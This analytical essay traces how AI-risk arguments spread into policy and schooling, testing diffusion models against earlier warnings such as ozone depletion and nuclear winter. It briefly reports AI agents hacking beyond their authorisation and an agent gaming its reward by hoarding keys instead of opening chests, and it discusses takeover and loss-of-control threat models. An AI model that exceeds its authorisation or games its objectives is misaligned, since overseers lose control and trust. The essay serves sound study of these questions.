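# How arguments about AI risk spread into policy debate and education, and how that spread can be forecast

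## What is spreading, and what counts as spread

An AI risk narrative is a connected account of how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe. It usually includes a timeline (an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability), a takeoff (the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and how fast it does so), and a point at which people lose control. For decades, such accounts had a small readership of mathematicians, philosophers and science-fiction enthusiasts. In May 2023, the heads of three leading AI companies signed a one-sentence version, and that September the president of the European Commission echoed it before the European Parliament. Social scientists call this diffusion, the spread of an idea through a population or a set of institutions over time.

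Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, but definitions vary, so two forecasts of AGI may be about quite different machines. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some politicians now use that word for AI in general, so its use in a speech is weak evidence of what the speaker believes.

### The chain of claims

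The full narrative consists of five linked claims: AGI arrives by some date, AI systems take over AI research, a rapid takeoff follows, the resulting systems have goals that differ from ours, and people lose control of them. They are different kinds of claims, and a person can accept some and reject others.

The date is a forecast, and we will eventually learn whether it was right. It is also the easiest part of the argument to separate from the rest. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asks about catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith chose that year so that readers would expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted, and he noted that the main arguments do not depend on any particular date.

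The second link combines measurements of how much AI research AI systems do now with a forecast that they will do all of it. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (September 2026), by 22 researchers including the machine-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, collects the current figures. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days. Both companies made these assessments themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic are among the 22, though InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026) notes that they signed in a personal capacity.

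The argument for rapid takeoff depends on how much automation would speed up AI research. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI today, and because software copies easily, automation could add the equivalent of millions more. What happens next depends on the returns to research effort, which the 22 researchers write as r. If r is above 1, each gain in AI ability adds enough research capacity to bring the next gain sooner, but if r is below 1, good ideas get harder to find faster than the workforce grows, and the acceleration fades. According to 董, in *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the researchers cite central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9, from historical data on three subfields of AI research. If research were fully automated and returns stayed similar, which are two big conditions, progress would run ten times faster after roughly a year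 and a half, and a year's advance at today's pace would take about five weeks. According to InfoCom's summary, the researchers concede that hardware limits, work that resists automation and diminishing returns could slow the process or prevent it. Carlsmith called the plausibility of such rapid escalation "a very open question", and he does not treat it as essential to the case for concern, so refuting fast takeoff would not refute the whole narrative.

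The claim that AI systems will have the wrong goals rests on how training works. Developers reward a stand-in for what they want, and the system may learn the stand-in. Thorstad (2026) criticises the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* but accepts its examples, such as an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He finds slightly wrong goals unsurprising, but the argument needs systems that give human disempowerment hardly any weight, and he thinks no known example comes close. As part of his case, he asked GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, and it refused with sensible reasons. A chatbot's answer is weak evidence about what a system does when it has tools and a target. 董 mentions a real case of AI agents hacking beyond their authorisation, though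 that is also a long way from disempowerment.

The last link, loss of control, rests mostly on instrumental convergence, the idea that power helps with almost any goal and that agents with very different goals will therefore seek it. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would raise the chance of achieving most goals.
- Intelligent agents will therefore pursue power.
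- They will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

The narrative needs the third, and in his view the usual defences do not establish it. He writes that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A defender can reply that an AI system might lack this restraint, but that is what the fourth link claims, so the fifth link is about as strong as the fourth. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separately lists a further precondition that popular versions tend to skip, which is that some systems must know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Carlsmith thinks that people might well contain early failures, through recalls, new laws or international agreements, before any of them grew into a catastrophe.

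Since each link presupposes the ones before it, the probability of the whole chain is the product of the conditional probabilities. Someone who assigns 80% to each of five links gets 33% overall, while 60% for each gives 8%. Carlsmith used six premises and estimated about 5% in 2021 and more than 10% a year later. He warned that his premises are worded too loosely to be the kind of forecasts a prediction market requires.

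Much of the public disagreement is about the final link. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) studied the friction between researchers who work on present harms, such as biased automated decisions, and researchers who work on catastrophic risk. They found that a root difference is how likely each side thinks AI that nobody can control is. One side considers the chance negligible for the foreseeable future, while the other thinks such AI is possible eventually. They add that the two-camp picture is a caricature, since people disagree within each camp and support many of the same policies across the divide. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) are harsher in *AI going rogue?*, which reviews 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and finds bold claims, often without support. Their finding applies more to the academic literature than to the best case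 anyone has made, because their sample leaves out books, blogs and reports, where advocates have done most of their arguing, and their search dates from September 2024, well before the companies' figures on automated research.

### The texts that carried it

The narrative is older than the AI industry. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline by the writer Luke Muehlhauser, starts with Samuel Butler, who feared in 1863 that machines would replace humans as the dominant beings on the planet. It also includes Alan Turing, who in 1951 expected machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas grew and mutated as they passed from mind to mind.

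The mechanism in the middle of the chain comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. His paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966; most later writers date it to 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He called it the last invention that people need ever make, provided that the machine is docile enough to explain how to keep it under control. Retellings often omit this condition. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, for example, ends the quotation just before it.

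Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, according to SuperintelligenceRecord, a critics' website that collects failed predictions. The century ended without such a machine, but the argument kept spreading. By 1970 Good was also thinking about how to spread it. He proposed an association to consider the subject and hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980.

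The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed these fragments into a systematic case. In an early essay, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he suggested that the step from human-level AI to superintelligence might take "days rather than years". His book *Superintelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2014) argued that a superintelligent system would be hard to control and could take over the world in pursuit of its goals.

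Then the texts got shorter. In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, dates the letter 22 March, but Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* gives 29 March as the date Bengio signed. The gap matters to anyone timing the press reaction. The letter listed propaganda and lost jobs alongside "nonhuman minds" that might replace us and the loss of control of civilisation. It gave no date for AGI and did not mention an intelligence explosion, though its footnotes cite Bostrom's book and Carlsmith's report.

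The second text of that year, announced on 30 May in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), was a single sentence of 22 words. It stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 signatories at launch. They included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. No leader from Meta signed. Of the five links, the sentence includes only the feared outcome, which made it easy to sign for people who disagreed about the other links. The organisers were open about wanting to spread the concern. Their preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), said the statement was meant to make severe risks easier to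 voice and to open up discussion.

From 2024 onwards, arguments about AI risk spread mainly through scenario essays, including *Situational Awareness* (2024), *AI 2027* (2025) and *Something Big Is Happening* (2026). According to 董, Hinton wrote on 3 October 2026 that the idea of an intelligence explosion is old, but that many frontier researchers have only recently come to believe it could happen soon. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion had been in print for about sixty years by then.

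### Five stages of diffusion

"Spread" can mean several things, and much confusion about how far the narrative has spread comes from measuring one kind and reporting it as another. Each stage below needs its own measure.

| Stage | What has happened | One measure |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The claim has reached a person | Subscribers to a newsletter that carries it |
| Awareness | The person knows of the claim | Share of survey respondents who say they have heard of it |
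| Belief | The person thinks it true | Share who agree with a worded statement |
| Salience | The person ranks the issue high against others | Share who name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem |
| Action | The person or institution does something | Signatures on a petition |

Exposure figures are easy to get, but they are also easy to overrate. When the pause letter came out, Akhil (2023), in *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed more than 25,000 subscribers, and by August 2026 the institute was claiming over 70,000. These counts don't measure how many subscribers open the newsletter. Signatures do measure action, but signing takes very little effort. By the same month, the pause letter had 31,810 signatures, and the institute's 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence had 134,015.

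The gap between belief and salience misleads people most. The Center for AI Safety cited a poll in which 61% of Americans believed that AI threatens humanity's future. Suppose that 610 of 1,000 people agree, but all 610 would rank AI sixth among problems, after prices, immigration, health care, crime and the quality of government. If all 1,000 then answer Gallup's question, which offers no list of answers, and each names one problem, AI gets no mentions. Belief is 61% and salience is zero, and the two results are consistent. People answering the first question only have to agree with a stated idea, while people answering the second have to think of it unprompted.

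People do not always pass through the stages in order. A legislator can act on a subject that hardly any voters rank as important, and a petitioner can sign because a friend did. An idea usually gets from its author to legislators through an intermediary, such as a think tank, a funder, a fellow in a congressional office or a journalist. The intermediary chooses a frame, or angle on the issue, such as extinction, jobs or rivalry with China, and may then pass on only one of the five links in the chain. A focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that draws attention to a problem, can raise salience within days without adding any argument.

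### A ladder of evidence for influence

When a politician uses the language of AI risk, it is tempting to credit whichever essay came out last. Four rungs of evidence, from weakest to strongest, keep that temptation in check:

1. A word from the narrative appears.
2. A speaker or document names a particular text, or quotes it recognisably.
3. A decision-maker says that the text changed their view.
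4. Drafts, citations or testimony connect a rule or a curriculum to the text.

Reusing a phrase, the bottom rung, is weak evidence that an argument has spread. Olson (2026), *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, an Axios report on the paper by the 22 researchers, ran under a headline about an "intelligence explosion". Good's phrase has been in use since the 1960s, and its appearance in a headline is not evidence that anyone went back to his work. Citation, the second rung, can also mislead, because people cite work they do not follow. The first work cited in the pause letter's footnotes on risk is *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper from the research tradition whose members objected most strongly to the letter.

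Bareis and colleagues offer several cases of influence, which differ in where they fall on the ladder. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission president, repeated the words "risk of extinction from AI" in her speech of September 2023. The wording identifies the source, which puts the case on the second rung, but it doesn't show whether the statement influenced her views or only gave her a phrase to use. California's bill SB 1047, which would have required safety testing of AI models, is higher on the ladder because, by their account, the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, helped to draft it. But Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024, and no rule resulted. Their remaining American examples are Elon Musk's personal ties to Donald Trump and those of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance, none of which qualify for any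 rung. Bareis and colleagues describe Andreessen as an accelerationist, someone who wants AI built faster, so his access to the White House is poor evidence that warnings about AI have reached it.

The third rung depends on self-report, and politicians have reasons to give flattering accounts of how they changed their minds. Self-report is still better evidence than inference from timing, particularly when the person gave the account before the position became popular.

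### Spread and truth

An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. The odds that a claim is true after seeing it spread equal the prior odds multiplied by P(spread | true) / P(spread | false). Fear, famous signatories and a vivid story help a false warning spread about as well as a true one, so this ratio is close to 1 and the spread barely changes the odds. For example, Good's argument circulated just as freely after his predicted date proved wrong, and neither its survival nor the missed date settles whether an intelligence explosion can happen.

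Expert opinion looks like an exception. If researchers changed their minds because of a measurement showing AI systems doing a quarter of a laboratory's work, that measurement is evidence that anyone can weigh directly. Newspapers that repeat the researchers' conclusion add no further evidence, however many there are.

By the same reasoning, the common charge that AI companies have a commercial motive for talking about existential risk has no bearing on whether the risk is real. On the day of the extinction statement, the Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the statement was a marketing ploy, and Bristow and colleagues agree that talk of existential risk has value for AI companies. A commercial motive would help to explain why executives signed and why the story spread.

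Diffusion is therefore worth forecasting in its own right, using two ordinary forecasting tools. The first is a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting probability or a typical delay. Earlier scientific warnings are the obvious candidates. The second is a set of resolution criteria, the written rule that decides how a forecasting question is settled. Without such a rule, two people could argue indefinitely about whether "Americans will take AI risk seriously by 2028" came true. "At least 5% of respondents will name AI in Gallup's most-important-problem question in some month of 2027" can be settled by checking the poll. It also specifies the stage of spread being forecast, which is salience and can't be measured by a poll on belief.

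## Models of how ideas spread, tested on earlier warnings

Forecasting how far and how soon the AI risk narrative will spread requires a model of how ideas spread. Marketing researchers and epidemiologists model how many people take something up and when. Political scientists describe how an issue gets a government's attention and what happens to it then. Nobody designed these models for warnings of catastrophe, but four such warnings are old enough to test them on: ozone depletion, climate change, nuclear winter and the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*.

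### The Bass model

The standard model comes from the marketing scholar Frank Bass. His paper *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969), whose title has two words in the wrong order, dealt with when people first buy a new kind of product. Bass assumed that people adopt either because of outside influence, such as advertising or the press, or because they imitate others who already have. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have adopted so far, then

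dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last factor, 1 − F, is the share who have not yet adopted. Each year a fraction p of them adopts through outside influence alone, and a further fraction qF adopts through imitation. This second fraction grows as more people adopt.

Take p = 0.01 and q = 0.5 per year, both within the usual range for consumer goods. At first, adoption runs at 1% a year and nearly all of it comes from outside influence. Imitation catches up when F reaches 2%, after about 1.4 years. Solving the equation gives

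F(t) = (1 − e^(−(p+q)t)) / (1 + (q/p)e^(−(p+q)t))

so F is 1.3% after one year, 6.6% after three and 19% after five. Growth is fastest at t = ln(q/p)/(p + q), a formula that *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a chapter of an online marketing text, also gives. Here that is ln(50)/0.51, or about 7.7 years, when 49% have adopted and another 13% are adopting each year.

A slow start is therefore weak evidence that an idea has failed. After three years, the idea in the example has reached a fifteenth of its eventual audience, and its growth peaks almost five years later. A long incubation may slow the start further. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that consumer durables with a longer gap between development and launch had a lower p and a later sales peak. In the example, halving p moves the peak from 7.7 years to 9.1. The argument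 about an intelligence explosion had an unusually long incubation, from the 1960s to the 2020s, but whether incubation affects ideas as it does consumer durables is an open question.

In the model, F can only rise, since someone who has bought a first refrigerator cannot go back to never having bought one. The model therefore suits awareness of a claim, which is more or less permanent, but not salience, which can collapse in a month when prices rise or a war starts. The equation also treats the product as fixed, whereas people drop and add links when they retell the AI risk narrative.

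### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

F is a share of *eventual* adopters, and nobody knows in advance how many there will be. Multiplying F by a ceiling, m, gives the share of the whole population. The table shows two Bass curves, one with a ceiling of 20% of the population and one with a ceiling of 60%. The first uses the values above, and the second uses p = 0.00333 and q = 0.48.

| Years since launch | Adopters if the ceiling is 20% | Adopters if the ceiling is 60% |
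|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.26% | 0.26% |
| 2 | 0.67% | 0.67% |
| 3 | 1.32% | 1.32% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 15% | 28% |
| 15 | 20% | 54% |

For three years the curves agree to two decimal places. In year five they differ by about a fifth of a percentage point, too little for a poll of 1,000 people to detect, since its margin of error at that level is more than one point. By year fifteen, a majority has adopted one idea and only a minority has adopted the other. The early data tell us a lot about how fast an idea is growing, but we can estimate its ceiling only after a noticeable share of the potential adopters have adopted the idea, and by then the forecast is much less useful.

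Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, show that the problem applies to S-shaped curves in general. If a process exactly follows the logistic, the simplest such curve, three perfect measurements are enough to recover the ceiling, but nothing guarantees that it does. They construct a family of curves that grow exactly exponentially until they reach half their ceiling, then slow down. Below that point, even infinitely many perfect measurements cannot distinguish a low ceiling from a high one. Fitting a simpler formula gives an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate comes from the choice of formula, so confidence in it is spurious. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, conclude that no one can precisely forecast the turning point of an epidemic that is still growing. They found that the difficulty persists even in synthetic data with no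 errors.

The errors also tend to go in one direction. Van den Bulte and Lilien, in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* (1997), observed that the estimated ceiling on adoption is often close to the number of adopters in the last period of data. When they refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as later data came in, each 10% rise in observed adoption raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%. In simulations resembling real marketing problems, the method could underestimate the ceiling by 20% and overestimate imitation by 30%. Adding parameters to make the model more flexible made the estimates shift even more as data were added. In a simulated contagion, Sandberg and colleagues found that the fitted turning point stayed near the date of the forecast until the actual turning point arrived.

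That bias has misled forecasters for decades. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert correctly predicted that American oil production would peak around 1970, but he also expected a global peak between 1985 and 2000, and forecasters kept announcing imminent peaks for decades while production rose. Sandberg and colleagues also cite a peer-reviewed forecast from July 2020 that put total COVID-19 infections at 14.12 million worldwide, but by September 2021 the count was at least ten times that. If an S-curve fitted to mentions of AI risk suggests that interest is about to level off, researchers should therefore suspect the method first.

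Forecasters have fewer things to estimate when they already know the ceiling, meaning the largest share of people an idea will reach. This is sometimes possible for awareness, since the share of adults who have heard of an idea can approach 100%, but belief has no such natural limit. The first people to take up an idea may also differ from everyone else, and if they do, their behaviour doesn't show how others will respond. The small early readership for AI risk, for example, did not represent voters.

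### Epidemics, sceptics and thresholds

Epidemic models divide a population into groups and set the rates at which people move between them. People have long compared the spread of ideas to that of disease, but few have fitted epidemic models to real data on ideas. In *The power of a good idea* (2005), Bettencourt, Cintrón-Arias and colleagues fitted them to the spread of Feynman diagrams, the drawings that physicists use to organise calculations about particles. The diagrams began to spread in 1949, and one of the team, the historian David Kaiser, had reconstructed who learned them from whom.

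The researchers went page by page through the main physics journals of the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union, counting authors who used Feynman diagrams. They could not rely on citations, because in the early years physicists often cited Feynman's papers without using his method, and by the early 1950s many used the method without citing him. A count of policy documents that cite a famous AI scenario would likewise include some that don't use its arguments and miss some that do.

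In the fullest model, a physicist starts out susceptible. After meeting someone who uses the diagrams, the physicist either adopts them at once or enters an incubating group, and may then adopt them later, with time or after further contact. The model also includes sceptics, who can turn a susceptible physicist into another sceptic, but who can also introduce the idea by arguing against it and so move that physicist into the incubating group. Scepticism had real influence in Moscow, where the physicist Lev Landau kept the diagrams out of his seminar and told an interested student that chasing such fashions would be immoral.

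The usual summary of an epidemic is R₀, the average number of new cases that one case produces in a population with no previous exposure. An idea spreads if R₀ is above 1. In the fullest model, the average estimates were 15 for the United States, 25 for the Soviet Union and 65 for Japan, far above most diseases. These values are high because people keep useful ideas for most of a career, which gave each adopter many years to pass the diagrams on, and not because the physicists were especially persuasive. I would not rely on the exact figures, since the same data for Japan gave 17 in a model without incubation and 105 in a model with incubation but no sceptics. Japan did have the highest R₀ in all three models.

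The six years of counts also could not show which side would eventually win, because the model fit them almost equally well whether the adopters or the sceptics had the higher R₀. The researchers resolved this by imposing the known outcome on the model, which isn't possible for AI risk because the outcome is not yet known.

In this model, a rival idea that recruits susceptible people has the same mathematical effect as vaccination. By analogy, someone who already believes that AI is mainly a threat to jobs, or mainly hype, may be harder to persuade to worry about extinction. But the model puts each person in only one camp, while people who disagree about catastrophe often support the same AI policies. Bettencourt and colleagues also caution that their example, Feynman diagrams, may not carry over to other ideas. The diagrams helped physicists publish, but most people who adopt a warning get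 no such reward. More than 80% of the diagrams' early users were graduate students or postdoctoral researchers, because older physicists did not retrain. If institutions take up AI risk in the same way, part of the delay will be the time junior staff take to become senior.

Practically every adopter had dealt repeatedly with other users before using the diagrams in print. Threshold models build on that kind of observation by assuming that a person adopts an idea only after a certain number of others have. Suppose everyone has ten close contacts, drawn at random, and needs to hear an idea from at least three of them before adopting it. When 5% of the population hold the idea, about 1% of people have three contacts who hold it. At 20%, about 32% do. If one source were enough, the figures would be 40% and 89%. An idea with a threshold can therefore show little growth for a long time and then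 spread quickly, and it spreads best in tight groups where the same person hears it from several others. A viral essay that reaches ten million people once each may convert fewer of them than the size of its audience suggests.

The physics data only partly support this. The researchers write that adoption at first contact was rare in every country. Their average estimates of 7% for Japan and 10% for the Soviet Union fit that description, but their estimate for the United States is 57%.

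Thresholds also make outcomes sensitive to small differences between groups. In the sociologist Mark Granovetter's 1978 example, 100 people stand in a square. One will riot unprompted, another will join if one person is rioting, a third needs two others, and so on up to 99. Everyone ends up rioting. If the person who needs one companion is replaced by someone who needs two, the riot stops at one person, although an opinion poll would show almost no difference between the crowds. The organisers of the 2023 extinction statement in effect worked on thresholds by collecting hundreds of signatures before publishing, so that a hesitant researcher saw all of those colleagues at once.

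### Three accounts of political attention

Widespread belief does not produce a law by itself. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) separates two questions that people tend to merge: why some problems reach a government's agenda when most do not, and why governments never adopt some of the policies that reach it.

The political scientist John Kingdon explained policy change using three streams, a model that Cairney and Jones (2016) describe and assess in *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach*. In the problem stream, attention shifts abruptly from one issue to another, often because of a focusing event. In the policy stream, specialists slowly develop solutions and soften their colleagues' resistance to them. In the politics stream, the people in power gain or lose the motive and opportunity to act, which can happen overnight with an election. Policy changes markedly when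 all three streams meet during a brief window. Since attention moves fast and solutions develop slowly, advocates do best to have a solution ready beforehand. Kingdon compared them to "surfers waiting for the big wave", since they can't create the opportunity themselves.

Kingdon's theory is easier to apply than to test. Cairney and Jones read 41 studies, mostly from a list an expert had chosen to show the theory at its best, and found few that engaged seriously with wider theory. Researchers can use it without a codebook or a hypothesis. After a law has passed, they can nearly always describe a problem, a solution and a political opportunity that came together. For forecasting, the theory is more useful as a checklist. A forecaster can ask whether an acceptable measure has already been drafted, and treat publicity without one as a poor sign for legislation.

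Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium describes how policy stays stable for long periods and then changes suddenly. It starts from the fact that governments, like people, can attend to only a few things at once. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) explains that small communities of specialists handle most issues most of the time, out of public view, and that a favourable image of the issue protects their control. Civilian nuclear power had such an image while people associated it with progress and expertise. When opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage, newcomers took an interest, the issue moved to other committees and agencies, and the specialists lost control.

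Baumgartner and colleagues' best worked example is American crime policy. In the late 1960s, press coverage of crime, congressional hearings and the share of Americans naming crime as the country's most important problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Afterwards the three measures stopped moving together. The researchers do not claim to know which one drove the others, since each reinforced the rest. They compare such changes to landslides on a sandpile, where one more grain can set off a slide of almost any size. The average yearly change can therefore mislead forecasters, because policy changes very little in most years and a great deal in a few.

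The two accounts differ over how quickly policy can change. Kingdon thinks specialists usually have to accept a new measure first, which takes years. Baumgartner and Jones think an issue can sometimes move to a venue with no attachment to the old policy, where radical change needs less preparation. A study in their collection compares Gallup's most-important-problem series with what American institutions did. Institutions' actions matched public priorities most closely where acting was easy, and less closely where rules made it hard. A committee can hold a hearing within weeks, whereas a statute needs majorities in two chambers and a president's signature. A rise in the share of Gallup respondents who name AI should therefore predict hearings better than it predicts laws.

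Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was more pessimistic about the public. He argued that interest in most American domestic crises follows a cycle of excitement and boredom that has little to do with actual conditions. It has five stages:

1. Experts are worried and the public is not.
2. The public discovers the problem with alarm, and with enthusiasm for solving it.
3. People realise what a solution would cost.
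4. Interest declines.
5. The issue enters a long twilight of occasional revivals.

Agencies and programmes created when public concern about an issue is high often survive after that concern fades. In the United States, governments have usually done most of their reorganising in a policy area during the peak of public concern or just after it.

### Four earlier warnings

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. The press took up the story within months. In 1978 the United States banned most CFC aerosols, and attention then faded for several years, much as Downs would expect. In May 1985, British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Twenty-eight months later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which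 limited production of the gases.

The ozone case fits Kingdon's account well, because spray cans had cheap alternatives in 1978 and by 1986 DuPont, the largest CFC producer, was prepared to accept international limits. It also fits the pattern of long quiet followed by sudden change. It fits Downs less well, because a measurement of actual conditions revived the issue. As with AI risk, a small group of researchers described an invisible mechanism before anyone had seen the damage, and a handful of companies made the product. But CFCs were one family of chemicals with replaceable uses, and nobody has proposed a replacement for advanced AI that would satisfy its customers. The ozone hole also gave people an agreed physical measurement of the feared harm under way. AI risk has no equivalent, although some people may come to treat the AI incidents of 2026 as one.

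The measured delay between warning and policy on climate change depends heavily on which warning is taken as the start. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965. A US National Academy of Sciences panel estimated the likely warming in 1979, and the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee in 1988 that warming had begun. The Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emissions targets, followed in 1997, so the delay was 32, 18 or 9 years. The starting point for AI risk is also ambiguous, since it could be Good's paper in the 1960s, Bostrom's book in 2014 or the two open texts of 2023.

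Climate coverage peaked around 1990, fell, and then reached higher peaks in 2007, 2009 and later. That is hard to reconcile with a single cycle ending in boredom, and a Bass curve fitted in 1992 would have put the peak much too early. Climate policy has mostly built up through many partial measures, which is closer to Kingdon's slow softening than to a sudden, large change. Climate change and AI risk both involve technology that makes a lot of money and benefits many people now, but whose future harm is disputed. Scientists can measure carbon dioxide and temperature continuously, however, while the central claim about AI concerns a loss of control that has not happened. A climate treaty that takes a decade can still affect the outcome, but on the shorter AI timelines, an AI treaty that took as long would come too late.

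Of the dangers policymakers might have worried about, nuclear winter spread fastest but led to the least legislation. Paul Crutzen and John Birks suggested in 1982 that smoke from burning cities and forests would block sunlight after a nuclear war. In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan took the idea to millions of readers in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, weeks before the full technical paper appeared in *Science*. Congress ordered the Pentagon to report on the question, which it did in 1985. By 1986 other modellers were arguing that the effect would be milder, and press interest was falling.

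No treaty or statute regulates nuclear weapons on the grounds of nuclear winter. The evidence for the warning's influence still reaches the third rung, a decision-maker's own statement, because Mikhail Gorbachev said in a 2000 interview that the research had been a great stimulus to act. He signed a major arms treaty in 1987, but he also had economic and political reasons to want one, and he gave the interview 13 years later. Of the four warnings, this one is perhaps the most like AI risk in its evidence. It concerned a catastrophe that nobody could observe in advance, it rested on models, and famous scientists took it to the public while colleagues disputed the details. But people already feared nuclear war, so Sagan only had to persuade them that it would be worse than they thought, whereas advocates on AI have to establish the danger itself.

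*The Limits to Growth*, published in March 1972, described a simulation of the world economy by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The group found that continued growth in population and industry would end in collapse during the twenty-first century. The book sold millions of copies. Sicco Mansholt, who became president of the European Commission the month it was published, had already cited the work in a letter calling for Europe to put less weight on economic growth. Mansholt endorsed the warning half a century before von der Leyen, a later Commission president, echoed the extinction statement, but it led to no binding limit on growth. Economists objected that the simulation gave too little weight to prices and new technology. Critics also wrongly claimed that the book had predicted oil would run out before 2000.

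The book's lead author, Donella Meadows, later described the process from the inside. In her account, reporters discover something new, seek out extreme statements and frighten everyone. Then they find some doubters, announce that the movement is in disarray, and drop the topic until they can discover it again. This resembles Downs's cycle, except that she blamed the press where he blamed the public, and she had watched the environment go through the full cycle twice. She also wrote that the excitement after the first Earth Day, in 1970, lasted almost a decade, so a single phase of the cycle can be long. Arguments about AI risk, like those in the book, depend on a long chain of modelling assumptions and are open to ridicule over dates. But the book called for whole societies to give up growth, and most proposals on AI are much narrower.

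The table gives the delays in years from the first prominent statement. The peaks in press coverage are approximate and would shift with a different choice of newspapers.

| Warning and starting point | Press peak | First binding rule | School curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone depletion (1974 paper) | About 1, then about 14 | 4 (US aerosol ban); 13 (Montreal Protocol) | No documented date |
| Climate change (1979 Academy report) | About 11, with higher peaks from 28 onwards | 11 (Finland's carbon tax); 18 (Kyoto Protocol) | 34 (US model science standards of 2013) |
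| Nuclear winter (1982 paper) | 1 to 2 | None after 44 | None documented |
| *The Limits to Growth* (1972 book) | Under 1 | None after 54 | None documented |

The treaty dates are the dates of adoption. The Montreal Protocol took effect in 1989, and the Kyoto Protocol not until 2005. The American science standards were a template that each state could accept or refuse, so the material took longer than 34 years to reach many pupils.

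Press coverage of ozone depletion, nuclear winter and *The Limits to Growth* peaked within about two years, but only ozone depletion led to a rule, so early publicity is a poor predictor of legislation in this group. Ozone depletion gave governments something specific and affordable to ban, which *The Limits to Growth* did not. Climate change falls between the two because there are many possible measures, but they are expensive. This favours Kingdon's model over those that count adopters, though it is easy to judge which solutions were affordable after they have been adopted. In the only case with a usable date for schools, they took up the warning last.

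### A small and biased sample

Two of the four earlier warnings led to a first national rule, after 4 and 11 years. The average of those delays, seven or eight years, is a poor forecast for AI risk because it leaves out the two warnings that never produced a rule. With all four included, the median delay is somewhere between 11 years and never. The success rate is also uncertain. Two out of four is 50%, but with so few cases a 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 93%.

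The cases are also famous, and fame is related to the outcome: people remember ozone partly because the treaty worked. Suppose that researchers issued 100 serious warnings, that ten became famous and five of those led to a rule, and that the other 90 led to nothing. Someone who studied only the famous ones would find a success rate of 50%, when the rate for all warnings was 5%. The higher figure may be closer for AI risk, because this warning is already famous, but it doesn't explain how the warning became famous. Which famous cases to include is also partly a matter of taste. Population growth would be an obvious fifth. *From the population bomb to the birth dearth*, a dissertation, tests a stage model of press coverage and public attention on that case, and its title reflects the shift from worry about too many births to worry about too few.

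To build a fairer reference class, researchers would start from a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every hazard that a scientific academy or a major newspaper warned about in 1975, and track what happened with each one, including those now forgotten. Until someone does that, we can infer from these delays that a gap of ten or twenty years between warning and rule is ordinary, but we can't use them to reliably estimate how likely a rule is to follow.

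## From forecasting essay to mass audience

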